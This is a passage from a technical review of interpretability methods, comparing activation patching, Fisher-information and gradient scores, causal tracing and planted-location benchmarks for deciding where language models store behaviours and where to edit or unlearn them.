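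To test this explanation, they took the 20 heads that activation patching ranked highest and estimated which earlier neurons supplied each head with the useful signal. Across six tasks and three Llama models, on average 34% to 37% of the neurons traced from a head also appeared in the weight-patching list. The overlap expected by chance is far smaller, since each model has hundreds of thousands of neurons.

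The overlap supports their explanation, but the two lists are not fully independent. The tracing method multiplies the weight changes from fine-tuning by a gradient, and so does the estimate that Sun and colleagues used to screen neurons for weight patching. Neurons that changed a lot could therefore rank highly in both lists.

Exact weight patching of every neuron in Llama-2-13B took about 20 days of computation, while the estimate took 28 seconds. The two methods agreed on only 49% of the top 1,000 neurons in that model, compared with 80% in the smallest model. Weight patching uses the actual change made by fine-tuning, so these results do not show which components would rank highly by Fisher information.

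### Ranking components by shared gradients

A method closer to Fisher information comes from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*. It ranks attention heads and MLP matrices from gradients in the weights, without corrupted prompts:

1. Take 100 examples of a task and write five paraphrases of each. Compute the gradient of the task's score for every paraphrase, then average the five gradients for each example.
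2. In each layer, treat the attention weights and MLP weights separately. Find the directions in weight space that account for 95% of the total squared size of the 100 gradients.
3. Score each component by how much its weights take part in those directions, divided by its number of weights. Multiply this by how consistently the gradients of its layer's attention or MLP weights point the same way across examples.

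The directions in the second step are the leading eigenvectors of a matrix similar to the empirical Fisher, which also averages products of gradients. But Zhang and colleagues average the gradients over paraphrases before taking products, and they differentiate a logit or probability difference instead of the log-probability of a label. The gradients of a logit difference do not automatically shrink when the network is confident.

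One of their baselines, Magnitude, sums a component's squared gradients and averages the total over examples. This equals the sum of the diagonal entries for that component, so it is the nearest equivalent to a summed Fisher score. Another baseline, Direction, uses only the consistency of a component's gradients.

To compare the rankings, Zhang and colleagues patched the highest-ranked heads together and measured how quickly the logit or probability difference changed as they added more heads. On the six tasks in their main comparison on GPT-2 small, Magnitude did little better than a random ranking, and Direction was often no better or worse. The full method performed about as well as edge attribution patching and two versions of EAP-IG. It lagged somewhat on three of the full set of 12 tasks.

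The full method and Magnitude start from the same gradients but combine them differently. Magnitude gives more weight to directions with larger gradients, while the full method weights every direction it keeps equally, which stops a few large ones from dominating. This plausibly explains the full method's better results, although it also includes the consistency factor.

Even when the curvature method succeeds, it may not recover the contrast used in patching. In the worked example, the direction for v accounts for 90% of the squared gradients and the direction for u for the other 10%. The method needs both directions to reach 95%, so it gives the two weights equal scores, whereas patching separates them completely.

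Zhang and colleagues tested their method against the known circuit for the indirect-object task, using the full list of 26 heads, including backup name movers. They measured average precision, which is high when a ranking places the circuit's heads near the top. Their method scored 0.694, compared with 0.86 to 0.89 for the edge-attribution methods and about 0.18 by chance. The top ten heads in both its ranking and EAP-IG's all belonged to the circuit. Their method ranked name movers higher than EAP-IG did (average position 2.3 versus 6.3), but missed many of the induction and duplicate-token heads further down the list.

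Averaging over more paraphrases did not improve the result. Average precision stayed between 0.65 and 0.68 for 2 to 15 paraphrases and was highest with 2. The method also still relies on part of the usual contrast, because calculating a logit difference requires both a right and a wrong answer.

The patching results are harder to interpret because the paper describes the test in one place as restoring clean activations and in another as inserting corrupted ones. On Pythia-160M, the method performed about as well as edge attribution on six of 12 tasks. On two tasks that involve comparing numbers, the scores were unstable for every method, including random ranking.

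Magnitude's poor performance is still the most direct evidence here that summing squared gradients can miss the heads that matter in patching. The tests covered only two small language models, so the two methods could agree elsewhere.

Mayner's unreviewed Goodfire experiment grouped pieces of weight matrices into mechanisms by their joint activity, and also tested Fisher similarity. The grouping by joint activity relied on an estimate of how much each piece matters on a given input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) calls this estimate causal importance and trains a function to produce it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

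Grouping by Fisher similarity did no better than chance on the networks where grouping by activity was almost perfect. On 27 constructed cases where grouping by activity failed, Fisher similarity scored 0.36 and K-FAC 0.31, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In a language model with 67 million parameters, removing groups found from joint activity harmed the chosen behaviours much more than removing groups found with K-FAC, but it also disrupted unrelated text more. The test somewhat favours grouping by activity, because causal importance already estimates each piece's effect on the output.

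### Interpreting agreement and disagreement

A difference between patching and curvature results means little if either method's results also change under other reasonable settings. Zhang and Nanda found that changing the metric or the corruption method could alter which heads patching detected. Before comparing the methods, a researcher should therefore repeat the patching with other reasonable settings and compute curvature both with and without the squared weights. Both methods should use the same prompts.

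| Patching effect | Curvature | Possible explanations | Useful next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The component carries the difference between the prompts, and the output is sensitive to its weights | Change the weights by a realistic amount and test new prompts |
| High | Low | The network is confident, or earlier components produced the signal | Delete or replace the weights, and trace the component's inputs |
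| Low | High | The component contributes equally to both prompts, a backup hides the patch, or the weights have a sensitive scale | Change the prompt pair, and patch suspected backups together |
| Low | Low | The component is unimportant, or another component can fully replace it | Ablate several components together |

Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when they are unlikely to make the same error. Saturation can make attribution patching and Fisher information miss the same component, so their agreement is less informative than agreement between exact patching and a test that makes a large change to the weights. Even high scores from both methods do not show that training stored the behaviour in a component.

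Both methods can also give a head a low score for the same reason. If other components fully compensate for changes to the head, then neither patching it nor slightly changing its weights may affect the behaviour, even if the head normally contributes to it.

### Using the methods in sequence

When matched prompts are available, patching is a natural first step. It can identify the heads and token positions that carry the difference between two inputs, and path patching can trace the signal back to earlier components. Researchers can then measure curvature in only the weights of those heads and earlier components, and delete or replace those weights to check the predictions.

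*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses curvature in this targeted way. It starts with attention heads whose roles are already known, such as induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token. It applies influence functions with EK-FAC to those heads' weights alone to estimate which training examples helped form them. For induction heads, it separately scores the weights that determine where the head attends and those that determine what it copies, then adds the scores.

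The calculation keeps the query and key matrices separate instead of multiplying them into one. Attention scores depend on the product of the two matrices. But K-FAC assumes a layer's output is linear in its weights, which holds for each matrix separately but not for their product.

Gradient scoring can come before patching when a behaviour has no obvious corrupted prompt. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the directions from their gradient method to choose where to patch. A researcher could score components on ordinary prompts, then design prompt pairs to test the highest-scoring ones. The patching test should also include some low-scoring components, because testing only the highest-scoring ones cannot reveal components that the gradient scores wrongly ranked low.

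## Whether a localisation shows where to edit

Researchers who have found the components behind a behaviour often go on to change the weights there. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Patching a component changes the behaviour, so the component drives it.
2. Because the component drives the behaviour, its weights hold what the behaviour depends on.
3. Changing those weights is therefore the best way to change the behaviour without harming anything else.

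A component can drive a behaviour without holding the relevant weights, for instance by passing on a signal that earlier layers produced. The weights that hold a fact also may not be the only good place to edit, because every layer adds to the same residual stream and a later layer can cancel what an earlier one wrote.

Suppose activation patching correctly shows that the MLP block in layer 6 supplies the whole logit difference of +4 between "Rome" and "Paris" on the Colosseum prompt. An editor can make the network answer "Paris" by rewriting layer 6 to add −4 instead, or by leaving layer 6 alone and training layer 12 to add −8 whenever the prompt mentions the Colosseum. Both edits give a logit difference of −4, so editing layer 12 works just as well on this prompt as editing the layer that patching identified.

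A successful edit at the located component is therefore weak evidence for the localisation. The natural control is to make the same edit at an equal number of randomly chosen components of the same size and type. Without it, researchers cannot tell whether an edit worked because it changed the right weights or because it changed only a few.

### Causal tracing and the success of edits

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues compared tracing with editing for each fact. They used GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and 652 facts from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs short factual prompts with false answers to insert. They kept only facts whose prompts GPT-J already completed correctly, so that there was knowledge to locate.

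For each fact, causal tracing gave one score per layer. This was the largest share of the lost probability that Hase and colleagues could recover at any token by restoring a window of five MLP layers. They then edited the fact at nine different layers, one at a time, with ROME, which makes a simple (rank-one) change to one MLP matrix. If p is the probability of the false answer, the success of an edit is

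rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

An edit that raises p from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.49 / 0.98 = 0.5.

At layer 6, the strength of a fact's tracing effect had a slightly negative correlation (−0.13) with how well the fact could be rewritten there. The correlation should be positive if tracing showed where to edit. At most other layers it was close to zero. ROME's rewrites scored 99% on average at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, even though the tracing effect for many facts peaked in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit.

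Hase and colleagues also fitted two regressions to predict the rewrite scores. One used only the edited layer, and the other added the tracing effect and let its influence vary by layer. The layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's scores were so high that tracing had little left to explain, and much of the 94.7% of variance explained by the choice of layer probably reflects the poor results at the last layer. When Hase and colleagues instead fine-tuned a single layer, the choice of layer explained 75.6% of the variance, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added only 0.2 percentage points.

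They then tried four other kinds of edit, some closer to what causal tracing does. The table covers four editing methods: ROME, MEMIT (which spreads its change over five layers), fine-tuning one layer, and fine-tuning five layers.

| Aim of the edit | Variance explained by the layer | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer | 67.7–94.7% | 0.2 points |
| Produce the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject | 6.7–75.1% | 1.5 points |
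| Erase the right answer | 64.3–92.5% | 0.3 points |
| Strengthen the right answer | 38.3–90.5% | 1.1 points |
| Force the right answer when noise hides the subject | 34.5–69.7% | 3.2 points |

Tracing explained at most 3.2 additional percentage points of the variance, when five layers were fine-tuned so that the model gave the right answer despite the noise. This task has little practical use, but it has the same input and goal as causal tracing. The choice of layer alone explained 63.4% of the variance, so tracing accounted for about 9% of the remainder. Even for this task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

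Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing failed because facts are spread over so many layers that any edit hits part of each one. For the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, they again found a maximum of 3.2 points. They reached the same conclusion with a second dataset, with GPT-2 XL, with paraphrased prompts, and with zero ablation in place of causal tracing.

### Two different questions

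Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, although only some do. An edit to one layer can then override what five or ten other layers have built up, as in the example with layers 6 and 12. They find this surprising, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, and swapping layers badly damages a transformer. They leave the idea for others to test.

Their more general explanation is that tracing shows where activations carry a fact during a run, whereas editing shows where changing the weights alters the fact that the model states. If so, editing results neither confirm nor refute tracing results. Tracing may still help with choices other than which layer to edit. It pointed to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average when it targets that token rather than others.

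The study covers short English prompts, two models of up to six billion parameters, and edits to MLP layers. It mainly measures whether the new answer appears, not whether the old fact remains in the weights. The edits at layers 6 and 12 would get the same rewrite score, even though only the edit at layer 6 removes the original association.

That difference matters more for unlearning, where someone may later try to recover the knowledge. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Hwiyeong Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines whether localisation shows where to edit in this setting.

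### Editing where the network looks up a fact

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that the value of a localisation depends on what the method measures. Causal tracing and attribution patching, which they call output tracing, score components by their effect on the final output. They expected these methods to favour components that extract a fact and turn it into an answer over the earlier MLP layers that look the fact up and write it into the residual stream. An edit that changes only the extraction leaves the fact in the stream, where a differently worded question might still reach it.

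Guo and colleagues used a different method to find the lookup layers in each dataset. For a dataset of 1,567 athletes and their sports, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the sport from the activations after each layer, and chose the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. CounterFact has too many possible answers for probing, so they used path patching twice, first to find the components that affect the answer directly, then to find the MLP layers that act on the answer through those components.

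The lookup layers of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B were fine-tuned to assign the wrong sport to 16 or 64 athletes, with other facts and ordinary text included in the training to limit side effects. The comparison runs trained components chosen by output tracing, random components, random MLP blocks, all the MLP blocks, or the whole model. The lookup layers, the output-tracing components and the random components had the same number of trainable weights.

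Edits to the lookup layers were the most robust. When the questions were changed to multiple choice, only these edits carried over to a meaningful extent, and their accuracy on the new answer was more than 40% higher than that of edits based on other localisations. In a second test, Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and asked about the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after edits based on causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

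Probes gave similar results. After edits based on output tracing, a probe could still read the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly. This test is less independent than the others because Guo and colleagues had also used probes to choose the layers.

The advantage was clearer on some tasks than on others. When the task was to reassign every player of one sport to golf, edits based on most localisations worked about equally well. On CounterFact, edits to the lookup layers held up better on paraphrased and multiple-choice prompts, but the relearning test did not distinguish the methods because the models relearned almost nothing after any of the edits.

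These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues. Edits based on output tracing often did no better than training the whole model, which supports the doubts about causal tracing. But path patching did find the lookup layers for CounterFact, so the problem seems to lie more in scoring components only by their effect on the final answer than in patching itself.

### Tracing combined with weight transplantation

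In *Where Identity Lives*, an unlearning study from August 2026, Ko, Jang and colleagues tested directly whether the components that tracing finds also store the knowledge. They taught vision-language models facts about invented people, such as where each person lived, and then tried to make the models forget some of those people. They assumed that a developer who receives a deletion request has data only about the people to be forgotten. The choice of which weights to edit matters more in this setting, because the developer has no other data to protect what the model should keep.

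They used three methods to choose the weights. The first was causal tracing, with a different person's photograph or name as the corrupted input. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, MLP blocks had their largest effect in layers 0–5 for names and layers 7–12 for faces. Attention had its largest effect in later layers, at the last token.

In the second method, weight transplantation, Ko and colleagues copied weights from the model that had learned the identities into the original model. Copying only the MLP weights gave about 80% of the improvement from copying both MLP and attention weights, and copying only the attention weights gave 58%. These add up to more than 100%, so the contributions overlap. The gain from each extra MLP layer peaked at layers 8–15, close to the layers that tracing had found for faces.

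The third method used Fisher information to predict side effects. For each person, Ko and colleagues computed squared gradients on questions about identity and on questions about the image, such as the colour of the person's hair. They then measured how similar the two sets were. Similarity was lowest in the language model's MLP blocks, which suggests that changing identities there should disturb vision least. But squaring removes the sign of the gradients, so high similarity does not necessarily mean that the two kinds of question conflict.

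Ko and colleagues tested the choice of layers by running the same unlearning procedure on different parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table shows the share of questions the model answered correctly about the people it was meant to forget and about other people.

| Weights trained | People to forget | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 84.0% | 83.4% |
| Whole language model | 60.0% | 73.5% |
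| MLP layers with the highest tracing effects | 50.0% | 76.8% |
| MLP layers with middling tracing effects | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| MLP layers with the lowest tracing effects | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| Random MLP layers | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Attention layers near their tracing peak | 74.0% | 76.5% |

The layers with the highest tracing effects gave the best balance of forgetting and retention. Tracing alone can mislead, though, because the attention layers had a strong tracing effect but training them caused little forgetting.

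The comparison with random layers is harder to interpret. Training those layers destroyed the model's knowledge of everyone, so the low score on the people to forget does not reflect selective forgetting. A weaker update to the same layers might have done less damage, so it would be fairer to compare the targets at equal levels of forgetting. All the results come from a single run.

The full method also trains the model to keep its original answers to questions about clothing, hair and background in the same photographs. With this addition, accuracy on the people to be forgotten fell to 36.0%, while accuracy on other people stayed at 74.9%. Ko and colleagues then retrained the model on 10% to 30% of the forgotten people. Accuracy on the remaining forgotten people rose by an average of 2.3 points, compared with 8.7 points when the same forgetting procedure had been applied to the whole language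 model. Some of this resistance to relearning may come from the added training on clothing, hair and background rather than the choice of layers.

The models had learned each invented person from a short, tidy profile. Information about real people appears in many forms across the web, and a model may store it less compactly.

### Shared structure as well as location

The harm from an edit may depend on how much the representations of the unwanted knowledge overlap with those of other knowledge, as well as on where that knowledge is stored. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested this with six language models, each with 254 million parameters and trained on the same Wikipedia articles. For part of the training, they let biology articles update only one attention head and 64 MLP neurons in each layer. The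 longer this restriction lasted, the more the models' representations of biology separated from those of other topics.

They then removed biology from each model with three standard unlearning methods. At the same level of forgetting, the models with the most separation lost about a quarter as much performance on other topics under two of the methods. Under the third, they lost about three-quarters as much, and the differences between models were within the margin of error.

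This is good evidence that a model's structure affects how cleanly one can unlearn from it, but the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of shared structure from that of location, because the same training that kept biology separate also put it in a small set of weights. Wybitul and colleagues did not give the unlearning methods the location of these weights, and they acknowledge that their training may have changed other properties of the models.

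### Circuits that move during training

A localisation describes the network as it is before the edit. Fine-tuning then changes the weights over many steps, and the components that matter may change with them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked circuits through fine-tuning in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They measured how far a circuit had moved by

distance = sum over connections of |patching effect now − patching effect at the start|

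While a model learned a new task, it was also trained to keep answering general science questions. Circuits moved on every task examined, and connections involving attention moved more than those involving MLP blocks. Some movement occurred even on examples the model had answered perfectly before training.

They then compared three ways of fine-tuning Mistral-7B: training every component, training the 800 components that circuit discovery had selected, and training 800 random ones with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices. Training the selected components gave better accuracy on arithmetic than full fine-tuning, but was not substantially better than training the random ones. The improvement therefore seems to have come from training fewer components.

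Papers on unlearning methods often report that located components do much better than random ones. Chen and colleagues suspected that this is because most of those methods remove factual knowledge, which depends more on MLP blocks, whose circuits move less. To test this, they used one unlearning task that removed knowledge of biology and another that removed induction (continuing repeated sequences), which relies mainly on attention. They measured forgetting as one minus the accuracy on the removed task.

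| Task to remove | Components trained | Forgetting | Accuracy on science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | 0.685 | 0.467 |
| Biology | Random | 0.716 | 0.441 |
| Biology | Located | 0.736 | 0.457 |
| Induction | All | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| Induction | Random | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Induction | Located | 0.955 | 0.367 |

Located components gave more forgetting than full training did. Random components achieved 96% of that gain for induction and 61% for biology. This pattern fits the explanation, but the evidence is thin because it comes from only one task of each type. Even for biology, the advantage of located over random components was only two percentage points.

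Training the located components worked better than training random ones only once the circuit was enlarged. Chen and colleagues infer that a small circuit leaves out components that become important later, and that freezing those components holds training back. But the best results came from training 3,000 to 3,500 components, nearly 80% of the total, which is close to ordinary fine-tuning.

A more direct test was to fine-tune the whole model, find the circuit in the result, then go back to the start and train only those components. On arithmetic, this gave clearly better accuracy than training only the original circuit. The result supports the view that the original localisation was out of date, but the method is impractical because it requires the full training run that localisation is meant to replace.

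Chen and colleagues also compared methods that locate components from gradients with methods that intervene on activations, and found that circuits selected by gradients moved less during training. On arithmetic, for example, a circuit found with edge attribution patching moved a distance of 1.27, compared with 1.42 for one found with ACDC. They suggest that gradients predict where training will go, since training follows gradients.

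This idea is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate it. Some of the methods fine-tune the weights while others edit them directly, so the update differs along with the localisation. Knowledge Neurons, which the comparison counts as intervention-based, also ranks neurons by integrated gradients. A circuit that moves less does not always perform better. On arithmetic, edge attribution patching had an accuracy of 0.73, slightly below the 0.74 of a method whose circuit had moved further.

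### Fisher masks against random masks

Fisher information is a gradient-based score that might identify which weights to change during unlearning. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) compared selecting weights by Fisher information with selecting them at random in a ResNet-18 image classifier. They mainly studied SalUn, a method that trains only the weights with the largest gradients on the images to forget. During this training, those images have random wrong labels and the rest keep their right labels.

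All conditions used the same starting network, objective and amount of training, and differed only in the mask, which determines which weights training may change. One mask used SalUn's rule, one was random, and one selected the half of the weights with the highest diagonal empirical Fisher information. In a further condition, every weight could change.

After training with any of these masks, the network never gave the forgotten class as its answer. Habbati and colleagues then checked whether they could still identify the class from the network's activations. They averaged the activations for five images of the class and tested whether the activations for other images of that class were closer to this average than to the averages for other classes. The table gives the percentage of those other images that were.

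| Weights trained | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| SalUn mask | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Fisher mask | 93.4% | 25.6% |
| Random mask | 93.9% | 26.7% |
| All weights | 93.6% | 27.4% |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5% | 25.5% |
| Untrained network | 25.5% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes of image, all four kinds of unlearning left the class almost fully recognisable. An equivalence test confirmed that their results were within five percentage points of one another. This is stronger evidence than not finding a significant difference, which could happen because the experiment was too small.

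CIFAR-100 is less informative on this measure because even a network that has never seen the class scores about the same. Linear probes gave steadier results on that dataset and also showed no meaningful difference between the masks.

The Fisher and SalUn masks performed alike partly because they contained nearly the same weights. Of the weights in at least one mask, between 83% and 94% were in both. For two random masks that each contain half the weights, the share would be one third, because they would have a quarter of all the weights in common and cover three-quarters between them.

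Habbati and colleagues attribute the equal success of random masks to where the gradients are large. On CIFAR-10, about 92% of the squared gradient for the forgotten class was in the later layers before they applied any mask, so training mostly changed those layers whichever weights the mask allowed. The gradient for the other classes was concentrated in the same way, which suggests that the pattern reflects the network more than the class to forget.

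SalUn's masks were also barely specific to a class. Masks for two different classes overlapped by 0.397 on average, and a mask for one class overlapped almost as much (0.395) with a mask computed from all the images to keep. A score based only on gradients from the images to forget seems to select weights that are sensitive in general.

The results do not rule out that Selective Synaptic Dampening would do better than chance, because that method uses the whole training set as a reference and shrinks the selected weights instead of training them. The results also do not apply directly to the K-FAC edit for memorised text.

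Habbati and colleagues also froze the last block and the final classifier, so that training could change only the earlier layers. The network still stopped predicting the forgotten class, and a linear probe could still detect it. The concentration of gradients in late layers can explain why different masks give similar results, but it cannot be the only reason the class remained detectable, because this also happened when those layers were frozen. Habbati and colleagues suggest that unlearning methods should directly penalise the unwanted information in the activations rather than rely on a better choice of weights.

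## Tests against known locations and shared benchmarks

Researchers often check a localisation by comparing it with one from another method. Suppose a network stores a sentence in ten neurons, and five of them are saturated, so small changes to them have almost no effect. Attribution patching and Fisher information may both identify only the other five. The two methods then agree, but both miss half of the neurons. Boglioni and colleagues call this kind of check circular because it uses one method's output as the right answer for another. Successfully editing the network at the identified location is no better a check, since Hase and colleagues found that edits often work just as well outside the layers that causal tracing identifies.

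To test a localisation method against an independent answer, researchers can choose in advance which weights will learn some new information, then check whether the method finds those weights.

### Sentences planted in chosen neurons

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) built one test with planted sentences and another with text that models had memorised in ordinary training.

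The planted sentences were 156 definitions of things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. All the models were trained on older data. For each sentence, Chang and colleagues took a fresh copy of the model and picked 0.1% (307 in GPT-2 XL) or 1% of its MLP neurons at random. They trained only the output weights of those neurons, which determine what each neuron adds to the residual stream. They stopped training when the average loss per token fell below 0.05, or a probability of about 95% for each token.

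They compared five ways of scoring neurons:

- Zero-out sets each neuron to zero in turn and measures how much the loss on the sentence rises.
- Activations multiplies the average size of a neuron's activation by the length of its output-weight vector.
- Integrated gradients adds up the gradient as the neurons' activations rise from zero to their actual values.
- Slimming learns a mask over all the neurons at once, with a penalty that favours switching neurons off.
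- Hard Concrete also learns a mask, but pushes each value in it towards 0 or 1.

Zero-out is the closest of these methods to exact patching, and integrated gradients is the closest to attribution patching, but none of them copies activations from a second prompt.

The second test used 505 passages that each of two Pythia models could reproduce almost word for word, and 105 that GPT-2 XL could. Nobody knows where the models store these passages, so Chang and colleagues set the highest-scoring neurons to zero and measured how much accuracy the model lost on the target passage and on the other memorised passages. They argue that this is a fairer test than editing by gradient descent, because setting neurons to zero gives the experimenter little freedom to produce the desired result by changing the wrong part of the model.

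The table gives the results for Pythia-2.8B. In the planting test, 0.1% of neurons held the sentence, and each method selected 0.1% of the neurons in every layer. The deletion test switched off 0.5% of the neurons in every layer except the lowest.

| Method | Planted neurons found | Accuracy lost on the target (points) | Accuracy lost on other passages (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 48.5% | 53.2 | 10.5 |
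| Slimming | 48.3% | 45.1 | 7.0 |
| Activations | 21.6% | 25.5 | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 18.0% | 30.3 | 2.1 |
| Zero-out | 16.5% | 25.9 | 2.5 |
| Random | 0.1% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Every method did far better than chance, but about half of the neurons selected by even the best method were wrong. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because each method selects the same number of neurons in every layer, while the planted neurons were placed at random and so were more numerous in some layers than in others. When Hard Concrete could select five times as many neurons, it found 87% of the planted ones in this model and 68% in GPT-2 XL.

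The two methods that learn masks have an advantage over zero-out because they consider many neurons together. Zero-out tests one neuron at a time, so it can miss neurons that compensate for each other. It did not come first even in the deletion test, which scores methods by setting neurons to zero. A scoring method that works on a small model may also do much worse on a larger one. In the smallest GPT-2, zero-out found 54% of the planted neurons, close to the 56% and 59% found by the mask methods. In GPT-2 XL it found 14%, compared with 48% for Hard Concrete and 35% for Slimming.

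The mask methods led both tests in every model. Chang and colleagues say that the two tests rank all five methods in the same order, but the order of the lower-ranked methods differs. Activations found more planted neurons than integrated gradients in both Pythia models when 0.1% of neurons held the sentence, but removed less of the target passage in the deletion test. This may be because planting a sentence lengthens the output-weight vectors of the chosen neurons, which would directly raise their Activations scores.

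In the deletion test, switching off the neurons that Hard Concrete found for one postal address also damaged the model's recall of other addresses. Similar interference occurred between poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Either Hard Concrete found the wrong neurons or the model uses some of the same neurons for related passages. Chang and colleagues cannot tell which, because they don't know the true locations.

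Memorised passages also seemed to be spread over many layers. When neurons in GPT-2 XL were chosen by integrated gradients, switching off a few in each of 47 layers erased the target passage more effectively than switching off the same total number in any single layer except layer 1. Switching off neurons in layer 1 also badly damaged the other passages.

Other researchers have since reused these methods. *Memorization Sinks* (2025), for example, applies Hard Concrete and integrated gradients with code from Chang and colleagues.

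### Personal details planted in scattered weights

LACUNA, the July 2026 test by Boglioni and colleagues, plants information in individual weights during training that also includes ordinary text. The researchers used OLMo models with one billion and seven billion parameters and divided 1,200 synthetic personal profiles into six groups. They assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights, which exclude the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two transformer layers. Text about a profile updated only its group's weights, while ordinary text updated the whole model. Unlearning methods then had to remove details from three of the groups and keep those from the other three.

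Boglioni and colleagues compared the model before and after unlearning to see which weights each method had changed. They scored every weight by how much it had changed, or by how far it had moved back towards its value before planting. From these scores they calculated an AUC (area under the curve), which here is the probability that a random weight from the groups to be forgotten scores higher than a random weight from elsewhere. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tried several scores and reported the most favourable one for each method.

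The table shows the results for email addresses in the smaller model. The two middle columns give the share of tokens the model still predicted correctly.

| Method | Email addresses to forget | Details to keep | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | 0.915 |

SimNPO trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely, without trying to locate them. AlphaEdit rewrites MLP matrices in a few early-to-middle layers, and MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to update. OracleGrad uses a simple unlearning objective but receives the true mask, so it can change only the weights that hold the details to be forgotten. Results for phone numbers, birth cities and driving licences were similar. Across all four kinds of detail and both models, the ordinary methods had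 AUCs between 0.500 and 0.516.

OracleGrad's high AUC follows from its design, since it could not change any other weights, so its side effects are more informative. In the larger model, SimNPO lowered scores on a broad test of knowledge by 25 to 31 percentage points, while OracleGrad lowered them by 1.5 at most. Boglioni and colleagues also tried to recover the forgotten details by retraining the models on other people's data. OracleGrad then leaked the fewest email addresses, although SimNPO did equally well on phone and licence numbers. Knowing the right weights therefore seems to reduce the side effects of unlearning and make some details harder to recover.

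The AUCs are weaker evidence about localisation methods because LACUNA scores the weights that an unlearning method changed, not a ranking of likely locations. A method could rank every weight correctly and still get a poor AUC if its training step then changed many weights outside the known location. SimNPO produces no ranking. AlphaEdit builds on causal tracing, but Boglioni and colleagues relied on earlier findings about which layers to edit and did not run causal tracing on their models.

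Scattering the weights at random also means that a method cannot score higher on LACUNA by choosing the right layer. The details to be forgotten occupy 15% of the eligible weights, and this share is about the same in every layer. Suppose a method picks five layers and changes every weight in them by the same amount. About 15% of both the changed and the unchanged weights hold the details, so the AUC is 0.5 whichever layers the method picks. The near-chance results for AlphaEdit and MemFlex are therefore not evidence that causal tracing or gradients point to the wrong layers. They do show that the methods were imprecise within the components they edited, because the AUC was no higher when measured only within those components.

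A version of LACUNA that tests whether a method picks the right component looks feasible. In preliminary experiments, Boglioni and colleagues planted profiles in whole attention heads and MLP neurons, and the models memorised about as much as they did with scattered weights. The researchers chose scattered weights because these require no assumptions about the model's architecture.

### Networks built around a known circuit

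LACUNA and the planting test concern where a network stores information. To check whether patching finds the components that carry out a computation, researchers need a network whose circuit they already know.

Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers know what every component does because the compiler assigned its role. But compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, so a method can succeed on them and still fail on networks with self-repair or overlapping functions.

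InterpBench, by Rohan Gupta and colleagues (2024), instead uses trained networks, whose weights are more like those of an ordinary network. The training makes each chosen component respond to activation patching as its part of a given program should, and discourages the other components from affecting the result. However, the known circuit is partly defined by patching, so the benchmark should favour patching as a way to find it.

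*MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark) includes a network of this kind that performs the indirect-object task. The benchmark scores each method by an AUC over connections, which is high when the method ranks the circuit's connections above the rest.

### The MIB benchmark

Most of *MIB* uses ordinary models, whose true circuits nobody knows: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. There are four tasks:

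- the indirect-object task
- addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits
- multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, with the answer given in the prompt
- multiple-choice school science questions, in an easy and a challenging set.

*MIB* tests each model only on tasks it can do. GPT-2 small answers 6% of the colour questions correctly, so the benchmark uses it only for the indirect-object task.

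In the circuit track, each method ranks a model's connections or components. The benchmark uses that ranking to build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and patches everything outside each circuit with activations from a matched prompt. The faithfulness f of a circuit is its logit difference, normalised so that 0 is the value with everything patched and 1 is the full model's value.

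Because faithfulness scores depend heavily on how researchers test a circuit, *MIB* fixes the prompts and the type of ablation. It also combines the results across circuit sizes into two scores. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve of faithfulness, f, against circuit size, and is higher when the circuit includes components that help with the task. The circuit–model distance is the area between that curve and the line f = 1, and is lower when the circuit behaves more like the full model. If f were 2 at every size, the performance ratio would be 2 and the distance would be 1. A circuit can outperform the full model by leaving out components that work against the answer.

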